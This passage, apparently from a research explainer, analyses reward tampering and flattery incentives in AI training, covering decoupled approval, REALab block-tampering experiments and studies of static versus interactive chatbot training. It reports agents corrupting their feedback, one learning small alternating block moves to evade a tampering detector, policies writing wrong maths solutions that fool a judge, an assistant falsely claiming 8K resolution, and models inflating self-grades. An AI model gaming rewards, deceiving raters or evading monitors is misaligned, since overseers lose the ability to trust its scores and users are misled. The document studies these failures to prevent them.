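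$$\mathbb{E}\big[c_{s'}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}[c_{s'} \mid s]\; \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big].$$

The last factor is zero. The derivative of a logarithm is $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$, and averaging over queries multiplies each term by $\pi$ again:

$$\sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\, \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(k \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(k \mid s)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

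The probabilities of all the replies add up to one, so making some replies more probable makes others less so. If every query gets the same bonus, these increases and decreases cancel on average, but not in any single update, so corruption still adds noise.

In ordinary training, $k = a$, so the reply that causes a bonus always receives it. The proof then fails at the second step, because the bonus and the score function depend on the same draw and their product doesn't separate.

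The last step works only if the policy being trained writes the queries. If another model wrote them, the probabilities in the sum wouldn't match those in the denominator, so the score function wouldn't generally average to zero and some of the corruption would remain.

The learner must also be able to draw the same reply twice by chance. If the rated reply always had to differ from the one the user received, the two draws would no longer be independent. Suppose there are only two possible replies, and the honest one cheers the user up, adding 0.3 to the next rating. The flattering reply would always be rated after the honest one was sent. With that boost it would score 0.8, while the honest reply would score its usual 0.6. Training would then penalize replies for pleasing people, which is a different mistake from the one the developer wanted to avoid.

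The result is about the direction of the average step. Uesato and colleagues also show that, for a policy that mixes two fixed policies in adjustable proportions, the average step never lowers true approval. They can't prove that training a neural network ends at the best policy, but the same is true of ordinary policy gradients with clean ratings.

### Flattery with and without decoupling

In the business-plan example, an honest reply deserves a rating of 0.6 and a flattering one 0.5, and sending flattery adds 0.3 to whatever rating comes next. Suppose the policy flatters half the time, and let $\theta$ be the log-odds of flattery. The score function is then $+0.5$ for a flattering query and $-0.5$ for an honest one. Decoupling makes the four combinations of queried and sent reply equally likely.

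| Sent | Rated | Observed approval | Push on $\theta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| honest | honest | 0.6 | −0.30 |
| honest | flattering | 0.5 | +0.25 |
| flattering | honest | 0.9 | −0.45 |
| flattering | flattering | 0.8 | +0.40 |

The average push over all four rows is −0.025, so flattery becomes less likely. Ordinary training uses only the first and last rows, where the sent reply is also the rated one. Their average push is +0.05, so flattery becomes more likely. Including the two middle rows changes the sign because in one of them an honest reply receives the bonus that flattery caused.

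If the policy flatters with probability $p$, an honest query gets $0.6 + 0.3p$ on average and a flattering one gets $0.5 + 0.3p$. The honest query gets 0.1 more at every value of $p$, and would still get 0.1 more if the bonus were 3 or 300.

### The one-third threshold

Under self-favouring influence, sending flattery adds 0.3 to the rating of a flattering query and nothing to that of an honest one. An honest query now gets 0.6 whatever the user received. A flattering query gets 0.8 if flattery went out and 0.5 if it didn't, for an average of

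$$0.8p + 0.5(1 - p) = 0.5 + 0.3p.$$

This exceeds 0.6 once $p$ is above one third, the same threshold as for learners in rotation. If the policy flatters a tenth of the time, flattering queries average 0.53, and training makes flattery rarer. If it flatters half the time, they average 0.65, and training makes flattery more common, which raises the average further. Ordinary training would choose flattery from any starting point, so decoupling still helps here, but only if the policy starts out flattering less than a third of the time.

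Everitt and Hutter (2018) made the general point earlier, in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, for learners that build a model of the reward from data. They argue that corrupted data is mainly dangerous when it leads the learner to keep favouring the behaviour that corrupts the data. Uesato and colleagues likewise suspect that their guarantee would still hold with high probability if self-favouring actions were rare enough at each step, but they leave the proof to others.

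The threshold is the gap in merit divided by the extra bonus that flattery gives to flattering queries, here 0.1 divided by 0.3. Any bonus that honest queries also receive cancels out. If flattery added 0.25 to every rating and another 0.05 to flattering ones, the threshold would be 2, and a probability cannot exceed 1. The assumption of equal corruption therefore doesn't have to hold exactly, as long as departures from it are smaller than the differences in quality that the developer cares about. But when two replies have nearly equal merit, even a slight extra bonus for flattery can determine which one is favoured.

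A low overall rate of flattery may also be misleading. The calculation applies to each context separately, and a model that seldom flatters may do so most of the time when someone shows it their first novel. The figure of one third also assumes that the influence fades after one rating. If a single flattering reply instead lastingly convinces the user that good advisers are warm, the threshold applies to the chance that the user has received any flattery so far. For a chatbot that flatters independently in 10% of its replies, that chance is about 41% by the fifth rating, which is over the threshold. A rate of about 8% per reply is enough to reach the threshold by then.

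### Q-learning needs a correction

The Q-learning version, DA-QL, keeps an estimate $Q(s,k)$ of the approval of each reply. It chooses the sent reply and the query separately, each with some random exploration. It then moves the estimate for the query towards the observed approval:

$$Q(s,k) \leftarrow (1 - \alpha)\, Q(s,k) + \alpha\, \tilde d, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\alpha_{\text{init}}}{M(s)\, \pi_K(k \mid s)}.$$

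$M(s)$ counts visits to the state, and $\pi_K(k \mid s)$ is the current probability of making that query. Dividing by this probability, called *importance sampling*, makes the steps larger for rare queries. A minimum exploration rate keeps the probability from getting so small that a step overshoots.

Uesato and colleagues found that decoupling without this division can fail even when their assumption holds. In their example, a good action has a true approval of 1, and a corrupting action has a true approval of 0 but adds 10 to the next rating. At any given moment, a query about the good action has an expected rating exactly 1 higher than a query about the corrupting action. But the policy changes during training, and when it favours the corrupting action, it tends both to take that action and to query it.

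In an invented example with two such periods, the learner picks the corrupting action with probability 0.9 on each draw in the first and 0.1 in the second.

| | Good query | Corrupting query |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating, first period | 10 | 9 |
| Average rating, second period | 2 | 1 |
| Plain average over all queries | 2.8 | 8.2 |
| Average with importance sampling | 6 | 5 |

The good query has a higher average rating in each period but a much lower one overall, because the learner asks about it mostly when ratings are low. Statisticians call this *confounding*, because the changing policy is a common cause of what the learner sends and what it asks about. Myopic Q-learners had a similar problem when playing the prisoner's dilemma against their own past, where one cooperative choice tended to follow another. Weighting each query by the inverse of its probability gives the two periods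 equal influence on both estimates, and the good query's estimate is again higher by 1.

In 100 runs of the two-action example from random starting estimates, the corrected learner favoured the good action more than 80% of the time in 98 runs. The uncorrected learner did so in 15 runs, and Q-learning without decoupling did so in none. DA-PG needs no separate correction because the score function $\nabla \pi / \pi$ already divides by the probability of the query.

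The same confounding could affect a chatbot if a developer trained one reward model on single ratings pooled from many versions of the policy. Flattering queries would be most common in the data from the versions that sent the most flattery. Asking the rater to compare two queries in one sitting should avoid this, because a bonus shared by both cancels out.

### Later contexts remain the model's own

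The sent reply goes into the transcript, the user responds to it, and the next context contains both. Training contexts therefore stay *on-policy*, meaning they contain outputs of the model being trained. This helps because the model is trained on the kinds of conversation it will encounter in use, including those that result from its own mistakes.

Decoupling cuts only the link from a sent reply to its own rating. The reply can still change what the user believes, what they ask next and how they rate later queries. Training doesn't reward the reply for these effects, because DA-PG uses a discount factor of zero and credits each rating to a query that the user never received as a message. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) makes the same distinction about rating individual actions in general, and calls decoupling a "particularly pure version" of that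 approach.

Another approach is to ask how a person would have judged if a harmless system had been acting all along. Everitt and colleagues, in their work on reward tampering, describe agents that optimise the reward function that would have resulted from a fixed "safe" policy, chosen to influence people as little as possible. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) groups decoupled approval with this approach. In decoupled approval, the baseline is the model's own policy, and a second sample is drawn from it. The one-third threshold therefore depends on how often the model itself flatters.

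The cancellation proof requires the queries to come from the model under training, but the sent reply can come from any source, as long as it is drawn independently of the queries. A developer could therefore send replies from a cautious older chatbot and have people rate the new model's queries. In the self-favouring example, $p$ would then be the older chatbot's rate of flattery, which would stay fixed as the new model changed. The new model would no longer train on conversations that it had helped to write.

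## Did decoupled approval work when tested, and what breaks it?

Uesato and colleagues tested decoupled approval in 2020 on simulated agents that collect apples and can move the objects that store their ratings. The policy-gradient version, DA-PG, disturbed those objects no more often than an agent with nothing to gain from doing so. Chatbots are a harder case because a rater has to read a reply to judge it.

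### Ratings stored in blocks

Kumar and colleagues built REALab, the 3D environment used for the test, to study *tampering*, in which an agent corrupts its feedback instead of doing its task. In most simulations the reward goes straight to the learning algorithm, so the agent can't interfere with it. REALab instead encodes each piece of feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push, carry or throw. Depending on which block the agent moves, it corrupts either the next reading or all future readings.

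In the Unlock Door task, small apples worth 1 each lie around a large room. Standing on a sensor unlocks a door to a large apple worth 10. Collecting the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small ones first.

The experiment needed a rater who knew the game well and could answer at every step, so Uesato and colleagues used a neural network. They first trained an agent on the true rewards, in a version of the task where it couldn't corrupt them. Its network learned estimates $Q(s,k)$ of the total reward to expect after action $k$ in situation $s$. The approval of a queried action was its estimate minus the average over all available actions $\mathcal{A}$:

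$$\delta(s,k) = Q(s,k) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{k' \in \mathcal{A}} Q(s,k').$$

These estimates include long-run consequences, so the approval agents could train with a discount factor of zero. The simulated rater scored actions only by how well they served the task, with no extra penalty for tampering.

The researchers measured tampering by comparing the feedback the rater gave with the number the agent read from the blocks. They counted an episode as tampered if the two differed by more than 10 at any point. This count includes accidents. The agent trained on true rewards crossed the threshold in 6% of episodes, even though it gained nothing by moving blocks.

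### Tampering rates and returns

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled Q-learning, no correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled Q-learning (DA-QL) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled policy gradient (DA-PG) | 6% | 13.7 |
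| Agent given true rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The standard agent optimised the total reward it read from the blocks and largely stopped seeking apples. The returns it observed were roughly 300 times those of the agent given true rewards.

Each result is an average over 5,000 episodes, but from only two training runs (three for the standard agent). Tampering rates differed by less than 3 percentage points between runs, except for the standard agent, whose rate varied by 20 points. Returns differed by less than 1 between runs, so the gap between 13.4 and 13.7 means little. The drop in tampering from 18% to 6% is much larger than the difference between runs, though two runs are few.

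It is less clear why DA-QL tampered more than DA-PG. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher writing in a personal capacity in the Alignment Newsletter, thought the difference could be noise. Uesato and colleagues suggested that importance sampling, the correction for how often the learner asks about each action, may work less well with a neural network than with a table of separate estimates.

Penalising tampering without removing the incentive for it can teach an agent to evade detection. The tampering detector caught every episode with tampering when tested on a standard agent it hadn't trained on. But a new agent, trained with the detector's output as a penalty, learned to alternate between the two blocks and move each a little at a time. In 46% of episodes, it tampered without triggering the detector.

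### How much was due to decoupling?

Most of the fall in tampering came from switching to approval and myopic training. For Q-learning, that switch cut the rate from 78% to 26%, about four fifths of the total fall. Sampling the query separately then cut it to 19%, and the correction cut it to 12%. The proportion is similar for policy gradients, although that comparison also includes a change of algorithm because the standard agent was a Q-learner. Nobody trained an agent on approval without myopia, or on myopic rewards without approval, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

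The agents' behaviour explains why the first step had such a large effect. An approval agent without decoupling mostly went after apples. If it came across a block on the way, it would throw the block to get a high reading and then go back to the apples. It had no incentive to look for blocks, because later readings didn't count. Myopia alone could therefore be enough to prevent tampering if every opportunity to tamper were far from the agent's usual path. How much decoupling adds depends on the layout, and in Unlock Door the agent's usual route to the apples sometimes passed close to a block.

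A second experiment suggests that decoupling can matter much more. Uesato and colleagues generated 1,000 small random worlds, each with ten states and four actions, and made the corruption larger in scale than the rewards. They counted a run as a success if the agent earned more than 80% of what its simulated rater could earn. DA-PG succeeded in every world, while approval policy gradient, which is just as myopic, succeeded in 35%.

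A chatbot trained on its users' ratings is probably more like the random worlds than the apple room, because every reply reaches the person whose rating is used to train it. In the apple room, an agent can collect apples without going near a block.

### When the rater approves of the wrong thing

The proof assumes that the rater's uninfluenced judgement is accurate. This was nearly true by design in REALab, because the simulated rater had already learned the task from the true rewards. The blocks could change the number that reached the agent, but not the rater's judgement. The experiment therefore tests whether an agent can learn from a good rater through a channel the agent can corrupt, but not what happens when the agent influences the rater's own opinion, which is the main worry with chatbots.

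In a second REALab task, Seek-Avoid, the agent has to collect some objects and avoid others. How often approval agents tampered depended heavily on the rater. This time the researchers trained the simulated rater to avoid tampering. Every approval agent then tampered in only 1% to 3% of episodes, with or without decoupling, compared with 68% for standard reinforcement learning. The researchers had also tried raters without this training. Those raters often tampered when they played the game themselves, and so did the agents that learned from their approval.

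Shah pointed out that the rater only has to avoid rewarding tampering, not penalise it. This removes the incentive to tamper, but Seek-Avoid shows that an agent can still learn to tamper when the rater is indifferent to it. Similarly, a chatbot might go on flattering users if raters score its replies only on whether they solve the problem. Developers who want less flattery need raters to give flattering replies lower scores.

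### When corruption is unequal

Decoupling cancels corruption that adds the same amount to the feedback for every query. REALab is a limited test of corruption that varies between queries. A displaced block distorts later readings no matter which action is being evaluated, so moving it probably can't raise the feedback for only one kind of action. But a user whom flattery has convinced that good advisers are warm would give higher feedback only to warm responses.

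DA-PG tampered no more than the agent given true rewards, even though corruption in REALab doesn't strictly fit the assumption. This fits the researchers' suspicion that self-favouring actions do little harm while they are rare, but the apple experiments didn't vary how often such actions occurred at the start.

The maximum on a rating scale can also make corruption unequal. Suppose the business-plan user can't give more than 1, and that sending flattery now adds 0.5 to the next rating. After flattery, an honest query and a flattering one would both get 1, so the user's ratings would no longer distinguish them. If the chatbot flatters with probability $p$, the average gap in favour of honesty shrinks from 0.1 to $0.1(1-p)$, which is only 0.01 at $p = 0.9$. Training still favours honesty on average, but noise could easily hide so small a difference.

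Real ratings do cluster at the top of the scale. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), evaluators gave the highest score, 5, to more than 80% of the replies from a model trained with RLHF. Comparing two replies directly might preserve differences that a five-point scale hides.

### From small tables to large networks

The strongest guarantees cover learners that store a separate estimate or probability for each action in each state. A neural network shares its weights across states, so an update in one conversation also changes what the model does in others. DA-PG's 6% is encouraging on this point. But the researchers evaluated the agents on their training tasks and left open whether an agent that behaves well under checks in training would still do so elsewhere.

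A learner also has to try the better action before it can learn from it. In the researchers' two-action example, where one action adds 10 to the next rating, DA-PG favoured the good action more than 80% of the time in 95 of 100 runs. In the five failed runs, the starting policy favoured the other action so strongly that the learner never explored enough. A chatbot that flatters in nearly every reply would have the same problem, because nearly every query sampled from it would flatter too.

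### Evidence from language models

There appears to be no published test of decoupled approval in the preference training of language models. The closest is *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025), in which models answered a question and then graded their own answers. The grade was the reward in one condition, while in another the model still produced a grade but the reward came from an outside measure of quality.

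On one-sentence news summaries, the models' grades for their own work exceeded measured quality by about 0.92, on a scale from 0 to 1, when those grades set the reward. The gap was still about 0.55 when training ignored the grades, which Africa and Ting attribute to overconfidence the models already had. The 0.55 probably overstates that overconfidence, because they measured quality with ROUGE, which counts overlap with a reference summary and seldom comes near 1 even for good summaries.

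Africa and Ting's experiment shows that a language model will exploit a rating it controls, and that cutting the connection helps. But they cut it by removing the corrupted rating from training, while decoupled approval would keep using that rating.

### Sending and reading

The claims below about chatbots are therefore inferred from the method and supported by experiments on related problems. A reply can affect its rating in two ways. Sending it changes the user or the conversation before the rating, and reading it in order to rate it can change the rater's mind. Decoupling protects against the effects of sending, because the reply being rated is sampled separately from the one sent, but not against the effects of reading, because the rater always reads the reply that gets the credit.

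Go back to the original numbers, where sending flattery adds 0.3 to whatever rating comes next. Suppose that reading a flattering query also adds $r$ to that query's own rating. With flattery sent at rate $p$, the average ratings are

$$\text{honest: } 0.6 + 0.3p, \qquad \text{flattering: } 0.5 + r + 0.3p.$$

The 0.3 still cancels, but training favours flattery whenever $r$ is above 0.1, whatever the value of $p$. Starting with a model that seldom flatters doesn't prevent this, although it does protect against self-favouring influence.

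Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, provide evidence that a model's output can mislead a judge just by being read. They trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems. A weaker Gemini model read each solution and voted on whether the final answer was correct, and these votes were the reward. The judge's weights were fixed and no user received the solutions, so sending a solution had no effect. The reward still rose while accuracy on new problems fell, because the policy had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Sampling a separate query, as decoupled approval does, would have made no difference, because each solution was already used only as a query.

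Adding a critic improved the results. The same policy also learned to argue against each solution, and the judge read the criticism before voting. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and then stayed high instead of declining. However, the critic could also mislead the judge. In early runs without a word limit, the criticisms grew longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right.

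Decoupling adds very little when an annotator who has never spoken to the chatbot reads a stored conversation and rates its last reply, because that reply can only affect the annotator by being read. Decoupling can help much more when live users give the ratings, but then a user has to read a second reply that isn't part of the conversation. That reply may also influence the user, and therefore their next message, although myopic training doesn't reward it for doing so.

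Decoupling suits assistants that take actions better than chatbots that only talk. In Shah's example, a personal assistant stores its user's satisfaction scores in a file that it could overwrite. The user can judge a proposal to overwrite the file while it is still intact, and only has to notice that overwriting it wouldn't help with anything they want. But if the assistant overwrites the file while exploring, refusing to reinforce the action won't undo the damage. REALab undoes it by resetting after each episode, but Shah doubts that this would be possible in many real cases.

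### Rating what never happened

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that decoupled approval may be harder to give, because the rater has to predict the results of an action that the agent didn't take. In a conversation, the user can see where the sent reply led, but they have to imagine what they would have asked after the unsent reply and whether its advice would have worked.

A reply can distort those predictions. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained shopping assistants on ratings from simulated customers who couldn't see the products' features. Each customer decided whether to buy something and rated the assistant before finding out if the product met their needs. The paper scored the real outcome as 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying something unsuitable, and up to 1 for a suitable product at the best price. During training, satisfaction rose while the average outcome fell below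 zero, so customers would have done better on average to buy nothing. In one case the assistant claimed two products had 8K resolution when neither did.

Decoupling wouldn't have corrected those ratings, because a customer who reads an unsent reply promising 8K resolution can judge it only by that promise. Liang and colleagues got better outcomes by showing raters simulated consequences before they gave ratings.

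The rater also has to predict what the chatbot would do next. Suppose the unsent reply asks the owner of the business plan who their customers are. That question is only worth asking if the chatbot would make good use of the answer. The simulated rater in REALab scored each action as though the agent would act optimally afterwards, but Uesato and colleagues note that approval should ideally reflect how the current policy would continue. The correct rating for the same question would then change as the chatbot improved, and they suspect people would find it unnatural to rate that way.

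## What does training on fixed human-written conversations prevent, and what does it cost?

Decoupled approval still sends the model's replies to a user but keeps their effects out of the model's score. In training on fixed conversations, the model instead writes one reply to a conversation that people finished before training began, a rater scores the reply, and the developer discards it without sending it to anyone. The reply can't make a later context easier, because the model never trains on a context it helped write. For the same reason, the model gets no practice at dealing with its own mistakes. In experiments with simulated users, this did no visible harm to the first reply of a conversation but lowered the score of the fifth by several points.

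### One reply and no answer

The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a stored conversation and cut it where the assistant is about to speak. The part before the cut is the *fixed prefix*.
2. Have the model write one reply, or several to compare.
3. Score each reply with a person or a reward model, and update the policy.
4. Discard the replies and draw another conversation.

To train the model on the fourth reply of a conversation, the developer supplies the first three as somebody else wrote them.

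Write $D(x)$ for the share of stored contexts that are $x$, and $r(x,y)$ for the score of reply $y$ in that context. Training then maximises

$$J_{\text{fixed}}(\pi) = \sum_x D(x) \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y).$$

In live conversation, $d^{\pi}(x)$, which is how often context $x$ comes up when policy $\pi$ writes the replies, replaces $D(x)$. A policy can then raise its score by writing better replies or by bringing about contexts where replies score well. With fixed prefixes, only better replies raise the score, because $D$ does not depend on the policy.

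An outer loop that selects among learners doesn't favor influencing later contexts either, because all the learners draw their inputs from the same store and no learner's past outputs improve its later inputs. In the business-plan example, honesty scores 0.6, flattery scores 0.5, and either response scores 0.3 more if the user has just been flattered. If that is true of a share $g$ of the stored contexts, an always-honest learner averages $0.6 + 0.3g$ and an always-flattering one averages $0.5 + 0.3g$, so the honest learner averages 0.1 more for any $g$. In live two-turn conversations, the flatterer would total 1.3 and the honest learner 1.2, so selection would keep the flatterer.

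This protection depends on stopping after one reply, which some methods that use fixed data don't do. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) counts Q-learning on stored logs as a static method, but Q-learning can credit a logged reply with rewards that came later in the log. If flattery preceded a rating of 0.9, the method can learn to favor flattery, even though the log never changes. Another variant starts from a fixed prefix, lets the model continue with a simulated user, and scores the finished conversation, so delayed influence returns for everything after the prefix.

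Human raters leave a smaller gap, since someone who rates hundreds of the model's replies in a week may get used to its tone.

### Influence through the rated reply

Fixed prefixes, like decoupled approval, don't stop a reply from pleasing or misleading the person who rates it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how this happens with sycophancy. The reward model learns to give higher scores to replies that mirror the user's views, and the policy then amplifies the agreement, which can happen even in single-turn conversations.

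Fixing the context doesn't keep a model from exploiting an automated judge's weaknesses, but a better judge helps. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), models trained against a small judge model learned to write very long replies, reaffirm details for no reason, ask needless questions and repeat recent turns word for word. Other tricks appeared after the researchers added a reward based on length. The same tricks worked less well on a much stronger judge, but it was too expensive to use in training.

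One modest benefit of training on fixed conversations may be that it rewards flattery less. The user in a stored conversation can't read the new reply, so a third-party annotator judges it instead, and that annotator has less reason to enjoy praise for, say, someone else's business plan.

It also matters who wrote the assistant's turns in the stored conversations. If people wrote both sides, no model has influenced anyone in the conversation. Developers more often have logs of an older model, such as WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) used WildChat for training in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. The older model may have flattered the users in such logs, in which case the new model learns which replies flattered users rate well. It still can't gain by flattering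 them further, because the logs are fixed, but adding its own logs later could restore the incentive from one training round to the next. Logged contexts are probably more like the ones the new model will be used in than contexts written entirely by people.

### Never answering its own mistakes

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the contexts a model was trained on and those it receives in use. Training on other people's conversations creates one by design. Wang and colleagues give the example of a maths tutor that makes a small error in its first reply. A real student would point out the error or become confused, and the tutor would then have to respond to a context containing its own error. A model trained only on sound conversations was not trained on such contexts.

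In one transcript from their tests, a simulated student asked a small Gemma model, before any multi-turn training, where the function $\sqrt{\sqrt{x^2-16}-3}$ is defined. The model merged the two constants and worked with $x^2 - 19$. The student explained that the 3 lies outside the inner root, but the model repeated the error through several more corrections, until the conversation reached its limit of 14 turns.

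Wang and colleagues put a limit on how much such deviations can matter. Their bound uses these quantities:

- $H$ is the number of assistant turns, counted from 0 to $H-1$.
- $\pi'$ is the policy that wrote the stored replies, and $\pi$ is the trained policy.
- $J$ is a policy's expected total reward over a live conversation.
- $R_{\max}$ is the largest size a single turn's reward can have.
- $\varepsilon_i$ is how much the two policies differ at turn $i$. For each context that $\pi'$ leads to, add up the absolute differences between the probabilities that the two policies give each reply, then average over contexts. The result runs from 0 for identical policies to 2 for policies with no replies in common.

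The bound is

$$|J(\pi) - J(\pi')| \le R_{\max}\,\big[\,H\varepsilon_0 + (H-1)\,\varepsilon_1 + \dots + 2\,\varepsilon_{H-2} + \varepsilon_{H-1}\big].$$

The multiplier of $\varepsilon_i$ is $H-i$, the number of turns that a deviation at turn $i$ can affect (turn $i$ and all later ones). To prove the bound, let $\Delta_t$ be the distance between the two policies' distributions of conversations at turn $t$. Both policies start from the same opening messages, so $\Delta_0 = 0$. Turn $t$ adds at most $\varepsilon_t$ to this distance, because users respond to the same conversation in the same way under both policies and so can't push the distributions further apart. The expected rewards at turn $t$ then differ by at most $R_{\max}(\Delta_t + \varepsilon_t)$, and summing over turns gives the result.

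If the deviation is the same at every turn, the sum becomes $R_{\max}\,\varepsilon\,H(H+1)/2$. With a deviation of 5% per turn ($\varepsilon = 0.05$) and a maximum reward of 1, the bound on the difference is $0.05 \times 15 = 0.75$ out of a possible 5 over five turns, and $0.05 \times 55 = 2.75$ out of 10 over ten turns. Doubling the length of the conversation nearly quadruples the bound. At 39 turns it reaches 39, the highest possible total, so it no longer rules out any possible difference.

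A policy that replaces 5% of its replies has $\varepsilon = 0.1$, because the measure counts both the probability that the old replies lose and the probability that the new ones gain. But the bound also allows for negative rewards, and if rewards lie between 0 and 1, half the bound is enough. The two factors of two cancel, so 0.75 and 2.75 are also the limits for a policy that replaces 5% of its replies when rewards lie in that range.

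### What the bound leaves open

Wang and colleagues' theorem doesn't establish their conclusion that errors in static training compound quadratically, meaning with the square of the conversation's length. It only sets an upper limit on the size of the difference between the trained policy and the old one. The true difference may be zero, or the trained policy could be better by 0.75. The developer hopes for such an improvement, which requires deviating from the old replies. Because the formula doesn't include the training method, the bound holds equally for a policy trained in live conversation and can't show that static training is worse.

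The same steps give a more useful limit on how far the training score can mislead. Suppose a developer rates the trained policy at every turn in stored contexts and adds up the scores. The live total can differ from that sum by at most

$$R_{\max} \sum_{i=0}^{H-1} (H-1-i)\,\varepsilon_i,$$

since the replies now come from the same policy and only the contexts differ. For $\varepsilon = 0.05$ this is 0.5 over five turns and 2.25 over ten.

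How close a model comes to these limits depends on whether it can recover from mistakes. Suppose the old policy always earns a reward of 1 per turn and the new one makes a mistake in 5% of its replies.

| Total reward lost | 5 turns | 10 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Limit from the theorem | 0.75 | 2.75 |
| A slip ruins the rest of the conversation | 0.70 | 2.38 |
| A slip costs only its own turn | 0.25 | 0.50 |

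In the last row, the loss grows in proportion to length. Wang and colleagues relate their theorem to a 2011 result by Ross and colleagues about imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert. If the learner trains only on the expert's path, its errors can grow with the square of the length. Ross and colleagues reduced this to linear growth with a method called DAgger, in which the learner acts, an expert shows what they would have done in the situations the learner reached, and the learner trains on those answers too.

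The comparison with chatbots is loose because any departure from the expert counts as an error in imitation, while some departures are improvements in preference training. Users can also help a chatbot recover by telling it that it has misunderstood.

Training on fixed contexts can do little harm when each step has a clear right answer. *S²LMR* (2026) trained a system to find a chain of relevant passages in long documents, giving it the correct earlier passages during training. At the document length used in training, its accuracy was within 0.04 of a version that also trained on its own earlier choices, some of them wrong. On longer documents, the version that also trained on its own choices got worse faster.

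### Static and interactive training compared

Wang and colleagues tested how much performance a model loses by training on fixed conversations. They used two tasks with Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, which had to help a simulated student with a hard maths problem and revise a document from vague instructions. The static version trained on stored conversations. The interactive versions held new conversations of up to seven rounds with a simulated user and were rewarded for the quality of the final answer or document. The tests covered 200 items per task, with a larger model, Qwen3-235B, playing the user. The editing score is BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference text.

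| Training | Maths, % correct | Editing, BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 82.3 ± 0.6 | 32.2 ± 1.5 |
| Static contexts | 85.0 ± 0.0 | 33.8 ± 1.8 |
| Interactive, prompted simulator | 89.3 ± 3.4 | 26.1 ± 1.2 |
| Interactive, calibrated simulator | 91.5 ± 1.3 | 34.6 ± 1.0 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations over three runs. The prompted simulator is a model instructed to act like a user, and the calibrated one had additional training on example conversations.

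The paper's own results contradict its claim that interactive training consistently beats static training. With the prompted simulator, interactive training gained 4.3 points in maths but lost 7.7 in editing, where it ended up below the original model. Calibration reversed the editing loss, but the resulting lead of 0.8 points over static training is within the noise. The 6.5-point lead in maths after calibration is the strongest evidence here that training on fixed contexts hurts performance.

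Even that figure is hard to interpret. The calibrated simulator was trained on conversations in which Qwen3-235B played the user, and Qwen3-235B also played the user in the tests. The model was therefore trained with an imitation of the simulated user it was tested with, and no real users took part at any stage. Interactive training also put the model's own replies into the context and rewarded all of them for the final result, so the effects of these two changes are hard to separate.

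It is also unclear whether the model learned to recover from errors, which is the paper's explanation for the gain. The researchers examined 29 problems that the original model got wrong and the calibrated one got right. They attributed 62% of these to solving the problem directly, 24% to reading the expression correctly the first time and 14% to better use of algebra. All three are ways of avoiding mistakes, and the model could have learned them by practising maths without practising recovery.

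### The cost, turn by turn

An older experiment, published by Gao and colleagues in 2024, separates the two changes. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with a 70-billion-parameter one playing the user. Their method, REFUEL, has the model hold a conversation, go back to a random turn, write a different reply and play out the rest again. The difference between the two final scores indicates which reply was better in the long run. They compared REFUEL with simpler methods that used either stored contexts or ones the model had helped produce, and scored either the last reply or everything that followed.

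The table gives the share of comparisons that each version won against the original model, with GPT-4 as the judge. The versions in all four rows use closely related update rules.

| Contexts | Replies trained for | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | the last reply | 60.0 | 51.2 | 51.6 | 46.4 | 48.4 |
| Stored | the rest of the conversation | 58.3 | 53.2 | 53.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 |
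| The model's own | the last reply | 55.2 | 51.6 | 54.2 | 52.4 | 57.8 |
| The model's own | the rest of the conversation (REFUEL) | 55.2 | 53.4 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 58.6 |

The first row shows fixed-prefix training in the strict sense. It does best on the opening reply, where the context contains only the user's question, so no shift is possible. By the fourth turn, it does no better than the original model.

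Each figure comes from 500 test conversations and has a margin of error of about 4 points, so most of the differences between neighbouring rows could be due to chance. The 9.4-point gap at turn 5 between stored contexts and the model's own contexts is less likely to be due to chance. With two other update rules, the gap at that turn was 3.6 points in the same direction. Some of the gap may arise because the versions that used their own contexts had already been trained with the simulated user that appeared in the test.

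At the fifth turn, the third row's score is less than a point below REFUEL's. Its training used the model's own contexts but gave early replies no credit for later scores. In this experiment, then, most of the late-turn benefit was available without rewarding replies for their effect on later turns.

Gao and colleagues also tested a set-up in which the model's earlier answers stayed in the context, but the user's questions came from existing datasets and didn't change in response. On a dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, training on the last reply gave a win rate of 79.6% with stored contexts and 80.2% with the model's own, which is no real difference. On a dataset of reasoning tasks, the figures were 70.4% and 73.4%. The smaller gaps suggest that much of the disadvantage of stored contexts may come from leaving out users' reactions to the model, rather than the model's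 own words. This is tentative, because the scoring also changed between the two set-ups. Scripted questions are also unrealistic, since they may not follow from what the assistant has just said.

Both research groups used stored assistant replies written by language models, whose style is probably closer than a person's to that of the model being trained. Conversations written entirely by humans could therefore involve a larger shift than these experiments measured.

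### Simulated users who are easy to please

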